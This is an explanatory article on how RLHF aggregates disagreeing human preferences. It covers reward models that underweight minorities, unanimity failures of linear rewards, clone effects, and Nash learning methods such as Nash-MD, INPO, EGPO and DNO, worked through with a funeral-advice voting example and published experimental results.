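| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Reported total | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Accuracy for the minority falls from 0.704 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Most of the drop happens by a ratio of 2:1, so a group doesn't have to be tiny to lose its influence on the reward. The weighted column is about the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, so a developer who checks a reward model on test data with the same mix of people as the training data could miss the problem.

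The trained language models followed the same pattern, though less clearly. GPT-4 compared their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. As the ratio went from 1:1 to 10:1, the win rate by the minority's standard fell from 52% to 45%, while the rate by the majority's standard stayed near 55%. With 50 prompts, chance can easily move a win rate by seven points. But the minority's rate also fell by about eight points in each of the other two pairs of groups, one divided over length and the other over friendliness.

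The experiment's two groups are GPT-4 following opposite instructions, which makes them unusually clear-cut. Real people differ considerably within their age group or political camp, so the loss for an actual minority may be smaller or harder to detect. The experiment is better evidence that a pooled reward can fail a minority than of how badly pooled rewards fail minorities in deployed systems.

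### When everyone agrees and the reward does not

Borda's rule respects a unanimous vote, which is the least one would expect of a voting rule. If everyone prefers y to y′, then anyone who prefers y′ to a third answer also prefers y to it, so y has the higher score.

This guarantee holds for a reward model that can give every answer its own score. Real reward models also have to score answers that nobody has compared, so they calculate the reward from features of the text, using the same parameters for all answers. The simplest kind is linear, with one weight per feature. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) illustrates the restriction with three answers and a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can only rank them in ascending or descending order. If the feature is length and everyone likes the medium answer best,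 no weight can put it first.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that the problem goes deeper. They assume that each person's own ranking comes from a linear reward, so the features are rich enough to describe everybody. Even then, there are populations in which everyone prefers one answer to another and the fitted reward ranks the two the wrong way round. The result covers Bradley–Terry training and a wide class of similar methods, namely those that minimise a convex loss. (Nasipuri and colleagues note that the published proof contains an incorrect value, which can be corrected without changing the result.)

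The proof starts from three answers with feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), which one part of the population ranks in that order and the rest in reverse. A similar set-up shows how the failure arises. Suppose two features describe funeral advice, how religious it is and how clear it is. Everyone values clarity. Secular people, 60% of the population, score an answer as clarity minus religiosity, and religious people as clarity plus twice religiosity. The training data contain many comparisons of two kinds:

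- The answers are equally clear, and one is a step more religious. The more religious answer gets 40% of the votes.
- One answer is a step clearer and a step less religious. It gets 60%, because religious people care more about the religious content than about the clarity.

The first kind of comparison gives religiosity a weight of −0.41. That weight alone explains the 60 to 40 vote in the second kind, so the fit gives clarity a weight of zero, although everybody values it. In a single added comparison, one answer is 0.2 steps clearer and 0.1 steps more religious than the other. Everyone prefers that answer, since secular people gain 0.1 from it and religious people gain 0.4, but the fitted reward scores it 0.04 lower than the other.

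The unanimous vote moves the weights in the right direction, but only slightly, because the two answers are so similar. With a hundred comparisons of each of the other kinds, the model still ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

Ge and colleagues prove that taking majority votes first doesn't help, since every linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair violates unanimity in some cases. They construct another rule that respects both unanimous votes and pairwise majorities, as long as each person's ranking fits the linear model.

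A more flexible reward may not be enough either. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show the same failure for rewards that are polynomials of limited degree in the features. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy also find that unanimity holds if the comparisons evenly cover all directions of difference between answers. That fits the funeral calculation, where no comparison in the bulk of the data varied clarity alone. Even with balanced data, the reward can contradict pairwise majorities.

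It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers often train the features along with the weights, so the linear model is a simplification, and that perfect unanimity is rare. Nasipuri and colleagues tested linear rewards on real judgments from the *Machine Deliberation* dataset. Their method for reducing conflicts with unanimous and majority votes produced 16% fewer conflicts than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Such conflicts therefore occur with real preferences, at least for linear rewards, and the method left most of them in place.

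### Counting the same answer twice

The Borda score is an average over the answers available for comparison, so adding another version of one answer changes the average even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Suppose the funeral chatbot also produces a′, a reworded copy of a that everyone likes exactly as much as a. The secular plans had equal Borda scores before the copy was added. Now c's score rises to 0.55 because it beats both a and a′, b's score falls to 0.5 because it loses to both, and a and a′ score 0.525 each. If the starting model gives all five answers equal probability, training at β = 0.1 gives c about 47% and b about 10%, whereas each had 33% without the copy.

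Voting theorists call such copies clones. Halpern and colleagues argue that clones are a particular concern for language models, because a model's answers tend to repeat a few ideas in many wordings. The number of versions of each idea then reflects the model's output patterns as much as anyone's preferences. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to find.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, whose work Halpern and colleagues summarise, call a method robust if adding an answer almost identical to an existing one gives the two almost the same reward and barely changes the rewards of all the older answers. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training is not robust in this sense. They therefore weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other available answer. Answers in a crowded region split that region's weight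 between them, so another copy adds almost nothing to the region's total. They prove that the weighted fit is robust if people's preferences change only gradually between similar answers.

Someone still has to decide which answers count as similar. A measure based on wording might rate the secular plan and the plan with a short prayer as nearly identical, while one based on religious content would rate them as different.

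Weighting also has to account for rare answers, not just duplicated ones. In the prayer example, the compromise plan ranks first only because everyone prefers it to the full religious service. If the full service makes up less than a fifth of the answers that people compare, the secular plan has a higher Borda score than the compromise. The share could easily be that low if the answers come from a model that seldom writes ones with traditional values, like the model that Zhang and colleagues sampled.

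However, no weighting would put d first in the original example. It loses every comparison with a different answer, so its Borda score is below 0.5 under any weighting. The weighted average of all the answers' scores is always 0.5, so some other answer must score higher than d.

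## How does Nash learning replace the reward with a game?

A fitted reward depends on which answers people happened to compare, because it compresses all the votes on an answer into one number. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, doesn't use that number. Instead, the developer trains a model to predict the vote between any two answers, has two policies compete for those votes, and looks for a policy that no rival can beat.

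### Predicting votes instead of scores

A reward model takes one answer at a time, while a preference model takes the prompt and two answers and outputs an estimate of P(y over y′), between 0 and 1. Munos and colleagues prompted a language model to choose the better of two summaries, then fine-tuned it on people's choices. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best estimate for each pair is the actual vote share. That share doesn't depend on how often the pair comes up or on what other answers exist, so adding a reworded copy of answer a doesn't change the predicted vote between b and c. With limited data, the estimates will still be better for the kinds of answers people compared most.

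The extra flexibility made little difference on the summaries. After training on 92,820 human comparisons, the preference model agreed with people's choices at most about 78% of the time, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size.

### The game with and without the penalty

Write P(π over π′) for the share of votes that policy π gets against policy π′, averaged over prompts and over the answers that each policy gives. The objective is

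π* = the policy π with the largest value of min over π′ of P(π over π′).

In words, the developer wants the policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible. The two policies' vote shares add up to one, which makes this a constant-sum game. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 then implies that two copies of π* form a Nash equilibrium. Cai and colleagues write the resulting guarantee as a chain, which in terms of vote shares reads

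P(π over π*) ≤ P(π* over π*) = 1/2 ≤ P(π* over π).

So, as explained earlier, π* gets at least half the votes against any rival.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the policy has to randomise if every answer loses to some other answer. In the funeral example, the equilibrium policy gives each of the secular plans a, b and c with probability one third and never gives the religious ceremony d.

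With the KL penalty, each policy pays for its own distance from the starting model and profits from its opponent's:

P_β(π over π′) = P(π over π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π₀).

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. It no longer guarantees half the votes against everyone, because the guarantee now covers the vote share and the penalties together:

P(π* over π) ≥ 1/2 + β · [KL(π* ‖ π₀) − KL(π ‖ π₀)].

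A rival that stays as close to the starting model as π* does can't get more than half the votes, but a rival that moves further away might. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, derive a condition that the equilibrium has to satisfy:

π*(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(P(y over π*)/β).

The Nash policy π* has the same form as the best policy under a reward, with the answer's vote share against π* itself in place of r(y). Since π* appears on both sides of the equation, the developer can't calculate it in one step and has to approach it in rounds. Vote shares differ by at most one, while rewards can differ by any amount, so the same β usually keeps a Nash policy closer to the starting policy. In their experiments, Munos and colleagues used β = 0.05 for the reward and β = 0.008 for the game.

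The game can lead to a different policy even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, because a policy can have a higher average reward than another and still lose most votes against it. Suppose one policy always gives an answer with score 0, and another gives an answer with score 10 in 40% of cases and −3 in the rest. The second policy has a higher average reward, 2.2, but gets only about 43% of the votes.

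### How far a policy is from equilibrium

The duality gap measures how badly a rival could beat a policy. Without the penalty it is

DualGap(π) = max over π′ of P(π′ over π) − min over π″ of P(π over π″).

The gap equals twice the best rival's vote share minus one, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. A chatbot that always suggests funeral plan a has a gap of 0.2, because a rival that always suggests c would get 60% of the votes. A chatbot that gives all four answers equally often has a gap of 0.05, because the best rival would get 52.5%. A chatbot that suggests only the three secular plans, each equally often, has a gap of zero.

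Finding the best rival is easy when there are only four answers. Nobody can search all the texts that a language model might write, so Zhou and colleagues calculate the gap only in small simulated games. For language models, they compare each policy with a handful of others. These comparisons can show that a policy is beatable, but a policy that wins them all might still lose to one that wasn't tested.

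### What goes wrong with a fixed opponent

IPO, or identity preference optimisation, is an earlier method that also works with vote shares but keeps the opponent fixed. As Cai and colleagues state it, IPO maximises

P(π over μ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where μ is a policy that the developer chooses in advance. If μ gives every answer equally often, an answer's vote share against μ is its Borda score, so IPO ranks answers in the same order as a reward fitted to the same comparisons.

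In the earlier example with a short prayer, the secular plan is the Condorcet winner, but the plan with the prayer has the highest Borda score. IPO with a small β therefore produces a policy that almost always suggests the plan with the prayer when the opponent gives all three answers equally often. A policy that always suggests the secular plan would beat it 60 to 40. That second policy is the equilibrium, even though the other 40% like the secular plan least.

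### Three types of people

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium suits a diverse population better than the reward optimum does. Their example has three answers and three types of people. Type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂. Each type is indifferent between the answers in the other two pairs. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and types 2 and 3 make up 1/3 + ε/2 each.

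The votes form a cycle for small ε:

- y₂ beats y₁ with a share of 2/3 − ε/2.
- y₁ beats y₃ with a share of 2/3 + ε/4.
- y₃ beats y₂ with a share of 2/3 + ε/4.

The Borda scores against the other two answers are 1/2 + 3ε/8 for y₁, 1/2 − 3ε/8 for y₂ and 1/2 for y₃. Without a penalty, a policy that maximises the fitted reward therefore always gives y₁ if ε is slightly positive and y₂ if ε is slightly negative.

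In the equilibrium of a three-answer cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margin between y₂ and y₃ is 1/6 + ε/4, so y₁ gets 1/3 + ε/2. By the same rule, y₂ also gets 1/3 + ε/2, and y₃ gets 1/3 − ε. The table shows both solutions for positive and negative ε.

| ε | Share of types 1, 2, 3 | Reward optimum | Equilibrium, y₁, y₂, y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
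| 0.03 | 30.3%, 34.8%, 34.8% | always y₁ | 34.8%, 34.8%, 30.3% |
| 0 | 33.3% each | three-way tie | 33.3% each |
| −0.03 | 36.3%, 31.8%, 31.8% | always y₂ | 31.8%, 31.8%, 36.3% |

The equilibrium is clearly more stable, but part of the contrast comes from leaving out the penalty. With β = 0.1 and a neutral starting model, the reward-trained policy at ε = 0.03 gives y₁ about 44% of the time, y₂ 24% and y₃ 32%. At ε = −0.03, the figures for y₁ and y₂ swap. This change is still larger than the equilibrium's, but the policy no longer jumps from one answer to another.

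The example is less convincing about diversity. When type 1 shrinks and type 3 grows, the answer that type 1 favours (y₂) becomes more likely, and the answer that type 3 favours (y₃) becomes less likely. The probability of each type's favoured answer therefore doesn't match the type's size, even though the equilibrium probabilities are the same three numbers as the group sizes.

### Training in rounds

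Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, is named after mirror descent, an optimisation method that here works by multiplying probabilities. The current policy is π_t and the step size is η. Each round has three steps.

1. Mix the current policy with the starting model to get an opponent m, with m(y) proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π₀(y)^(ηβ). This is a geometric mixture, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities.
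2. Find each answer's vote share against this opponent, P(y over m).
3. Make the next policy's probability of y proportional to m(y) · exp(η · P(y over m)).

With only the three secular plans, a neutral starting model, β = 0.1 and η = 1, the current policy might give plan a 50% of the time and plans b and c 25% each. Mixing this policy with the starting model lowers a to 48.3% and raises b and c to 25.9% each. Against that mixture, a gets 50% of the votes, b gets 47.8%, and c gets 52.2% because it beats the overused a. The next policy gives a 48.3% of the time, b 25.3% and c 26.4%. At equilibrium, each plan would be given a third of the time.

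With suitably shrinking steps, the policy after T rounds satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (β²(T + 1)).

This bound guarantees a distance of 0.01 after 80,000 rounds at β = 0.1, and after 12.5 million rounds at β = 0.008, the value used in the experiments. These figures are for the worst case, so actual training may be much faster.

A language model doesn't store a separate probability for each possible answer, so Munos and colleagues approximate the update. They sample one answer from the policy and another from the mixture, then use the preference model to estimate the expected vote between them. If the policy's answer gets more than half the vote, after a correction for the KL penalty, they adjust the network to make that answer more probable.

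In self-play, the current policy itself is the opponent. INPO, short for iterative Nash policy optimisation, is a method of this kind. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, write out the update behind it, which differs from Nash-MD only in the opponent. The next policy's probability of y is proportional to

m(y) · exp(η · P(y over π_t)).

INPO samples pairs of answers from the current policy and has a judge pick the winner of each pair, without estimating these vote shares. It trains the winner's log-probability to rise by a fixed margin relative to the loser's, using the squared distance from that margin as the loss. If the judge picks winners at random in proportion to the votes, an answer's wins and losses average out to its vote share. Hu and colleagues point out that developers usually just label the higher-scoring answer as the winner, which breaks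 this assumption.

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) first estimates each answer's vote share against the current policy, then fits the policy to that estimate, also with a squared loss, according to *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026).

### Why the last policy has to be good

Self-play can cycle. SPO, by Swamy and colleagues, has a simple update, which *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) restates. It multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η · P(y over π_t)) and rescales. If the policy favours funeral plan a, then c gains because it beats a. Once c is common, b gains because it beats c, and then a gains again because it beats b.

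With only these three plans, the policy even drifts away from the equilibrium. The three plans' vote shares against any mix of them average one half, so the multiplication adds η/2 to their average log-probability. Rescaling subtracts more than η/2 unless all three vote shares are equal. The average log-probability therefore falls in every round, so the KL distance from the equal mix grows.

Swamy and colleagues proved that the average of all the policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium, a property called average-iterate convergence. An algorithm has last-iterate convergence if its final policy approaches the equilibrium. This difference matters for releasing a model, because a developer who wanted to use the average would have to store every version from training and pick one at random for each prompt. Averaging the networks' parameters would give a single model, but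 Munos and colleagues acknowledge that it may not behave like the mixture of policies.

| Method | Opponent in each round | What converges, under the theory |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | A fixed policy | No guarantee against stronger rivals |
| SPO, SPPO | The current policy | The average of all policies |
| Nash-MD | The current policy mixed with the starting model | The last policy, in the game with the penalty |
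| INPO | The current policy | The last policy, in the game with the penalty, if it stays near the start |
| EGPO | The current policy, then a provisional next one | The last policy, with or without the penalty |

Cai and colleagues also say that COMAL and MPO, two other recent algorithms, have last-iterate convergence. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified the condition that INPO's guarantee depends on.

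The paper's own algorithm, EGPO, starts each round with a provisional step. It then finds the vote shares against the provisional policy and uses them to take the real step from the original position. This lookahead dampens the circling. The bound on the distance to the equilibrium is multiplied by (1 − ηβ) each round, so it shrinks much faster than 1/T in the long run. But the proof requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible answers. At β = 0.1, halving the bound takes about 63 rounds with four answers and about 14,000 with a thousand, and a language model can write far more than a thousand answers.

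These proofs also assume that the algorithm can find out how every answer would fare. In practice, it gets feedback only on the answers it samples, and a policy rarely samples answers to which it assigns low probability. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li et al., 2026) shows that this can make standard iterative Nash learning exponentially less efficient as 1/β grows. For scale, exp(1/β) is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. The paper's method adds deliberate exploration, which removes this exponential dependence.

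### What the experiments measured

In their original paper, Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarization with a model from Google's T5 family. They varied how much of the starting model went into the opponent, from none, which is self-play, to all, which is a fixed opponent. A much larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each comparison. The table gives each version's share of the votes against a model they had trained on a reward.

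| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Votes against the reward-trained model |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

The policy trained against a fixed opponent, the starting model, did worst by far. It beat that model 94% of the time, less often than the reward-trained model, which beat it 99% of the time. Munos and colleagues suspect that the fixed-opponent policy had learned to exploit the preference model's errors against that one opponent.

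The advantage over the reward is less certain. Sampling error is at most 2.3 percentage points, yet the result drops by eight points between weights of 0.125 and 0.25 and then recovers, so the outcome probably varies a good deal between training runs. The reward and preference models also differed in quality. Munos and colleagues say they meant the experiment to show that the method works in practice, not that it is superior.

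Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft reported a much larger gain with Direct Nash Optimization (DNO). The exact version of DNO has a theoretical guarantee that applies to the average of its iterates. In the practical version, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a stronger model adds another, and an AI annotator scores them all. The researchers then train the model with the DPO loss on pairs of answers whose scores differ widely, and repeat the process. A seven-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 7% to 33%, corrected for length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers.

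Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt the practical version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, with experiments run in 2024. After three rounds, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. GPT-4o also supplied the stronger answers, scored the candidates and judged the results. Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that a judge model favours models trained on data it generated. When they replaced GPT-4o with open-weight annotators, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral 82%. The rest of the gain could have come from this bias, or the new annotators could have been weaker. Each result comes from a single run.

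Zhou and colleagues compared EGPO with other game-based algorithms on safety-related prompts, using a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. EGPO's best version had a 77.4% win rate against the starting model, compared with 72.9% for Nash-MD and 71.9% for MPO. In direct comparisons, it beat MPO narrowly, with win rates of 50.6% to 53.1%. The judge was another Gemma model, which had also provided the training feedback. That is appropriate for testing the algorithms, because their task is to find the equilibrium of a given preference function. But the results are only weak evidence of what people would prefer, and the comparison includes no reward-trained model.

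Hu and colleagues adapted INPO to two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The generator produced eight images for each prompt, five automatic scoring models ranked them, and the researchers trained on the images with the best and worst average ranks. The same five models also judged the results. On three sets of test prompts, the new method won 73% to 79% of comparisons with the original generators, averaged over the five models. That was 1.5 to 5 percentage points more than online DPO, which trains on newly generated images without the game-based update. With the larger generator, the method scored slightly below online DPO on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its description.

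### Cycles or online training?

Every win rate in these experiments comes from an automatic judge. Even if people agreed with the judges, the gains wouldn't show that representing cyclic preferences helps, because Nash-learning methods differ from ordinary training in other ways. Most of them collect new answers from the model as it improves, whereas standard DPO learns from a fixed set. Research that Tsai and colleagues cite attributes much of online methods' advantage to this fresh sampling. Tsai and colleagues also describe practical DNO as an iterative form of DPO that doesn't inherit the theory's guarantees.

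The labels in practical DNO can't represent a cycle among the answers to one prompt, because the annotator scores each answer and scores always produce a ranking. The average ranks that Hu and colleagues use for images have the same limitation. Their comparison with online DPO is valuable because both methods learn from fresh samples, so fresh sampling can't explain the remaining gap of 1.5 to 5 points. The most likely explanation is the anchor, the model that training keeps the policy close to. Online DPO uses the starting model, pure self-play uses the previous policy, and an equal balance of the two worked best in their tests.

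Learning from a stronger model also explains part of DNO's gain. The win rate fell by 6 to 10 percentage points when Tsai and colleagues left out GPT-4o's answers, left out data from earlier rounds, or accepted only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer won. Methods without a game can also do well on the same benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0. Tsai and colleagues report published scores of 44.7% for SimPO, a relative of DPO that assumes transitive preferences, and 42.6% for INPO. Both started from versions of Llama 3 8B, but SimPO's starting model had already had more training, so we can't tell from these scores which method is better.

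Zhou and colleagues report non-transitive behaviour in their preference model. MPO gets fewer votes than Nash-MD against the starting model but beats Nash-MD directly. This is not a Condorcet cycle, because both beat the starting model. The majorities in their table all follow one order, with EGPO first, then MPO, then Nash-MD, and the starting model last. In the summarisation test, the best Nash-MD model also beat every other model. Cycles between individual answers could still exist, because each of these figures is an average over many prompts.

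The most direct attempt to measure the value of modelling cycles is by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. They split the log-odds of each vote into two parts:

log[P(y over y′)/P(y′ over y)] = r(y) − r(y′) + c(y, y′).

The scores r describe a ranking, and the term c describes cyclic preferences, with an average of zero for each answer. For the funeral votes, the scores put answers a, b and c level and 0.41 above d, and the term c adds 0.41 for a over b, b over c and c over a. The split also saves computation. A model that processes two answers at once needs 28 comparisons to cover eight answers, while this one processes each answer once and calculates the votes from a score and a short list of numbers.

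On a benchmark for reward models, the combined model was more accurate than Bradley–Terry scores alone, by 1.23% in one example with a small network. Huang and colleagues stress its results on ties, which are different from cycles. A policy they trained with the model reached 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and outperformed SPPO with ordinary scores. But they also changed the training schedule for that test, teaching the ranking first and the cycles later, so the improvement may not be due to the cycles alone.

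Cycles may be more common when the judge is a language model. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) reports that such judges often rank A above B and B above C but not A above C. A method that handles cycles may then only be compensating for one judge's inconsistency, whereas in the funeral example everyone was consistent and the cycle came from disagreement between people.

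## Does the Nash solution protect a minority?

Munos and colleagues recommend Nash learning partly because its policy can vary its answers when people disagree. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, go further and present this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences without a KL penalty. Whether it does depends on which answers the policy mixes.

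### An old voting rule

Without the penalty, the Nash policy is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average in majority comparisons. Peter Fishburn proposed the rule in 1984. Germain Kreweras had suggested a version in 1965 that counts only which answer wins each comparison (Brandl and Brandt, 2026, *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*).

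Write the margin of y over y′ as M(y, y′) = P(y over y′) − P(y′ over y). A policy π is a maximal lottery if, for every answer y′,

sum over y of π(y) · M(y, y′) ≥ 0.

The Nash policy for the funeral example passes this test. It gives a, b and c a third of the time each. Against plan a, these three answers have margins of 0, −0.2 and 0.2, which average to zero. The average margin is also zero against b and c, and it is 0.2 against d. Since no single answer beats the policy, no mixture of answers can either.

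*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that Nash learning reaches the same solution if indifferent people choose at random, as they do in the funeral example.

The Nash solution gives a Condorcet winner all the probability. Suppose y* is the winner and a policy gives it with probability q. Against a rival that always gives y*, the policy ties when it also gives y* and gets less than half the votes when it gives anything else. Its average vote share is therefore below half unless q = 1. This holds whether y* beats the other answers with 51% of the votes or with 99%.

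Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two answers tie, the equilibrium mixes at least three answers whenever there is no Condorcet winner.

### A bare majority gets every answer

With only two answers, there is a Condorcet winner unless they tie. Kim and colleagues point out that Nash learning without a penalty therefore has the same weakness as reward training in this case: the larger group always gets its answer, however slim its majority, and a tiny shift in opinion can switch the result entirely to the other group's answer.

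How a developer cleans the data can also change the majority verdict, as Ghafouri and colleagues found when they filtered out inconsistent raters. If a policy had to choose between two answers based on such a verdict, the filter would determine its entire output.

Sudden changes can also happen with three answers. Suppose b beats c and c beats a, both by 60 to 40, while a and b are almost tied. If a is slightly ahead of b, the preferences form a cycle, and the equilibrium chooses a and b about half the time each. If b is slightly ahead, b is the Condorcet winner and a is never chosen. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes similar sensitivity to shifts in the balance between two language groups, and proposes choosing the lottery with the best worst case over a range of plausible populations.

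The KL penalty softens the outcome. With two answers and a neutral starting model, the equilibrium condition from the previous section reduces to

log[π(y)/π(y′)] = (P(y over y′) − 1/2)/β.

Reward training replaces the vote share minus a half with log[P(y over y′)/P(y′ over y)], which is about four times as large when the vote is close. The table shows how often each policy gives the more popular answer.

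| Share preferring it | β | Nash policy | Reward-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.1 | 52.5% | 60% |
| 51% | 0.01 | 73% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 73% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.01 | 99.995% | almost 100% |

At the same β, the minority's answer is more common under the Nash policy than under the fitted reward. In the funeral example with β = 0.1, the Nash policy gives d 11% of the time, compared with 0.6% under the fitted reward. The 11% figure assumes that the starting model gives all four answers equal probability. If the starting model gives d only 1% of the time, the Nash policy gives it 0.4% of the time. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used in their experiments, the Nash policy gives d about once in 800,000 answers.

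### Who the mix leaves out

Without the penalty, the Nash solution never gives answer d, although 40% of people rank it first. This is because the Nash solution only gives answers from the Smith set, the smallest non-empty set of answers that each beat every answer outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. In the funeral example, the Smith set is a, b and c, because each beats d and none of them beats both of the others.

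Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium gives only answers from the Smith set, again assuming no ties. This property is called Smith consistency. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, use a simple argument for it. Take a policy that sometimes gives answers from outside the set, and build a rival by removing those answers and scaling up the rest. When the original policy gives an answer from inside the set, it gets half the votes on average, because the rival gives those answers in the same proportions. When it gives an answer from outside, it loses. Its total is therefore below half. (If it gives no answers from inside the set, any member of the set beats it.)

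The mix in the funeral example thus reflects a disagreement within the secular majority. Each secular type gets its favourite plan a third of the time. The religious 40% don't care which secular plan they get, so the mixing doesn't benefit them. A random person gets their first choice only 20% of the time.

If the religious group grows while the three secular types remain equal in size, its members still never get d as long as they are a minority, even at 49.9% of the population. Once they reach 50.1%, d is the Condorcet winner and everyone always gets it.

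Even an answer in the Smith set may never appear. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers, where every comparison splits two to one:

- y₁ beats y₂.
- y₂ beats y₃ and y₄.
- y₃ beats y₁ and y₄.
- y₄ beats y₁.

All four responses are in the Smith set because they form a cycle in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, y₃ beats y₄, and y₄ beats y₁. But the only equilibrium gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ a probability of one-third each. Although two-thirds of people prefer y₄ to y₁, y₄ has probability zero because it loses to y₂ and y₃.

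### Does mixing become almost certain?

Liu and colleagues argue that Condorcet winners become rare when there are many possible answers. They assume that m raters each rank n answers at random, following the Luce model. Every answer y has a positive weight λ(y). A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks each later choice from the remaining answers in the same way. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely.

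The theorem keeps the number of raters fixed, at three or more, and limits how far apart the weights can be. Apart from logarithmic factors, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists then shrinks in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half the number of raters, rounded up. That is 1/√n for three raters and 1/n for any even number. So with enough answers, the equilibrium almost certainly mixes. The probability of at least one Condorcet cycle approaches one even faster, at an exponential rate.

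These cycles come from asking only a few people. In an infinite population that follows the Luce model, the share of people who prefer y to y′ is λ(y)/[λ(y) + λ(y′)]. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with r(y) = log λ(y), so the population has no cycles. If a single answer has the highest weight λ, it is the Condorcet winner, and Liu and colleagues prove that Nash learning and reward training both produce it.

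For example, suppose one answer has a weight of 10 and each of 100 rivals has a weight of 1. About 91% of the population prefers the favourite to any one rival. If only three people vote, each rival has a 2.3% chance of winning at least two of the votes, so on average about two rivals beat the favourite. With thousands of voters, almost certainly none would. The mixing in the three-person case reflects who happened to be asked, and it doesn't protect a minority because everyone in this model draws their ranking from the same distribution.

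Developers often collect only a few judgments on each prompt, but Nash learning trains its preference model on many prompts and raters, so the model's predictions should be closer to the population's vote shares than to the choices of three people. The limit on the weights is also questionable. Most of the texts a language model could write are nonsense, and adding more nonsense wouldn't threaten a good answer's majority. Rewordings of the best answer could threaten its majority, because they would almost tie with it. The policy might then vary its wording but still express only one view.

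The result about Condorcet winners still holds if a fixed number of raters, somewhat less than half, have arbitrary preferences. This allows for a real minority, but the theorem guarantees only that the policy will mix answers, not that the mix will include anything the minority wants.

### How often real preferences lack a winner

A Condorcet cycle doesn't always lead to mixing. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them, so the Nash policy always gives the fourth. How often a Nash policy mixes therefore depends on how often there is no Condorcet winner, which is less often than there is a cycle.

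Liu and colleagues randomly drew the population shares of the six possible rankings of three answers and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. Real elections vary more. *BallotRank* (2026) covers local elections in Scotland and polls on a free online voting platform. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examines a broad collection that also includes non-political rankings, such as those of cities.

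| Data | Cases with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 1,070 Scottish council elections | 98.7% |
| 22,309 online polls | 73.6% |
| Broad collection of elections and rankings | 86% |
| City rankings within that collection | 37% |

Some cases have no winner because of a tie rather than a cycle. In a further 8% of the broad collection and 28% of the city rankings, some option lost to no other but tied with at least one. Ties are more likely with few voters, so the lower rates for some datasets may partly reflect small electorates.

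None of this shows how often people's votes on a chatbot's answers have a winner, because a language model can produce far more answers than an election has candidates. The designers' judgments in *TASTE* are more relevant, since they concern AI-generated work. Their cycle rates were no higher than the 21.1% expected from random rankings, but with only 80 cases for each criterion, cycles could still be fairly common.

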